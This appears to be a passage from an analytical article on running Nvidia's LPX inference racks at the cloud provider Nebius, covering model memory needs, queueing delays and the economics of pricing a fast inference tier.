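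The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Lockwood quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "is set to be one of the first customers of the chip". The report is plausible because OpenAI had complained about Codex's speed on Nvidia's GPUs. Since then, OpenAI has offered its Ultrafast mode on Cerebras hardware and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, so it no longer depends on LPX for fast output. Nvidia's August release doesn't mention OpenAI, but it lists only AI clouds as adopters, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the plan.

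### Choosing which models to load

Any cloud that installs LPX has to choose which models to keep loaded, because weights take up space in SRAM even when nobody is using the model. Of the three models that Nebius featured on its product page in November, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need at least 13 racks and Kimi K3 at least 22. MiniMax M3, which Nebius lists at 128 billion weights, would fill exactly one rack at 8 bits per weight and need a second for the program and the KV caches.

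Nebius lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 862 billion weights instead of 1.6 trillion, probably because the model's files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte and the lower figure counts each pair as one. A buyer who relied on Nebius's figure would plan for seven racks instead of 13.

Gemma 4 31B, which fits in one rack, is an obvious first choice for Nebius.

Token Factory also lets companies adapt open models with their own data, and serving these versions takes more memory because each fully retrained copy has its own weights. Three copies of Gemma would take up 93 gigabytes and leave space for about seven conversations of 100,000 tokens. In principle, a rack could keep rarely used copies in its DRAM and load one when a request arrives, though it is unclear whether Nvidia's software allows this. The links to that memory carry 3.2 terabytes per second, so loading Gemma would take about 10 milliseconds.

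Nebius already removes models from its shared service. Its *model deprecation jun 22* lists eleven entries for withdrawal in June 2026, seven of them fast versions. For five of those seven, the ordinary version is not on the list. This may reflect weak demand for speed, or Nebius may simply have been making room for newer models.

### Keeping the racks busy

An LPX rack generates tokens so quickly that its operator needs many customers to keep it busy. The average request in the TraceLab logs of coding agents produced about 4,800 output tokens. At 3,400 tokens per second, a rack serving one user at a time could handle about 61,000 such requests a day.

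Filling all of that time would ruin the service. Suppose that calls arrive at random, average 500 tokens and have to wait in line for the rack. If the rack is busy for a fraction u of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the generation time multiplied by u/(1 − u):

| Share of time the rack is busy | Average wait | Speed including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 s | 1,700 tokens/s |
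| 80% | 0.59 s | 680 tokens/s |
| 90% | 1.3 s | 340 tokens/s |

At 90%, the customer gets a tenth of the advertised speed. A real LPX rack should do better because it could work on several users' tokens at once. Nvidia has not published how much each additional user slows the others, and a cloud provider would need that number to decide how many users to accept.

Large models make capacity harder to adjust. Nebius promises autoscaling, which adds machines as traffic grows, but a second full copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need another 13 LPX racks. It would be impractical for an operator to keep that many racks idle to handle peaks in traffic.

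### Pricing the fast tier

Nebius has sold faster inference as a separate option before. Its *Enterprise inference for open-source AI* describes a Fast tier for interactive work and a cheaper Base tier for background jobs, both available through the same interface. Nebius could offer LPX as a third tier.

Nebius' existing premiums for the fast versions of models are modest. In January 2026, its *Token Factory pricing* listed DeepSeek R1 at $6.00 per million output tokens for the fast version and $2.40 for the base version. Across the six models with both prices, the fast version cost 1.5 to 3.3 times as much as the base version.

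Prices at that level might not cover the electricity. The fast version of Qwen3-32B, which is almost the same size as Gemma, cost $0.60 per million output tokens. A rack that sent 3,400 tokens per second to one user all year would produce 107 billion tokens and earn about $64,000 at that price. At 600 watts per chip and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its LPUs would use $108,000 of electricity. The cloud would have to charge $1 per million tokens to cover that bill alone. If the 11,000 tokens per second in Nvidia's stage demonstration was a total for several users, that price would fall to 31 cents. Neither price includes the cost of the rack, the GPUs or the staff.

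Nebius also has to decide whether to charge extra for input. For DeepSeek R1, it charged 2.5 times as much for both input and output in the fast version as in the base version. Since LPX does not speed up prefill, developers of coding agents would prefer to pay the premium only on output.

Dedicated endpoints would avoid much of this guesswork, because the customer rents the capacity and the cloud provider no longer has to fill it. The customer would get the rack's full speed, but would also pay for the capacity while its agents wait for tests to finish.
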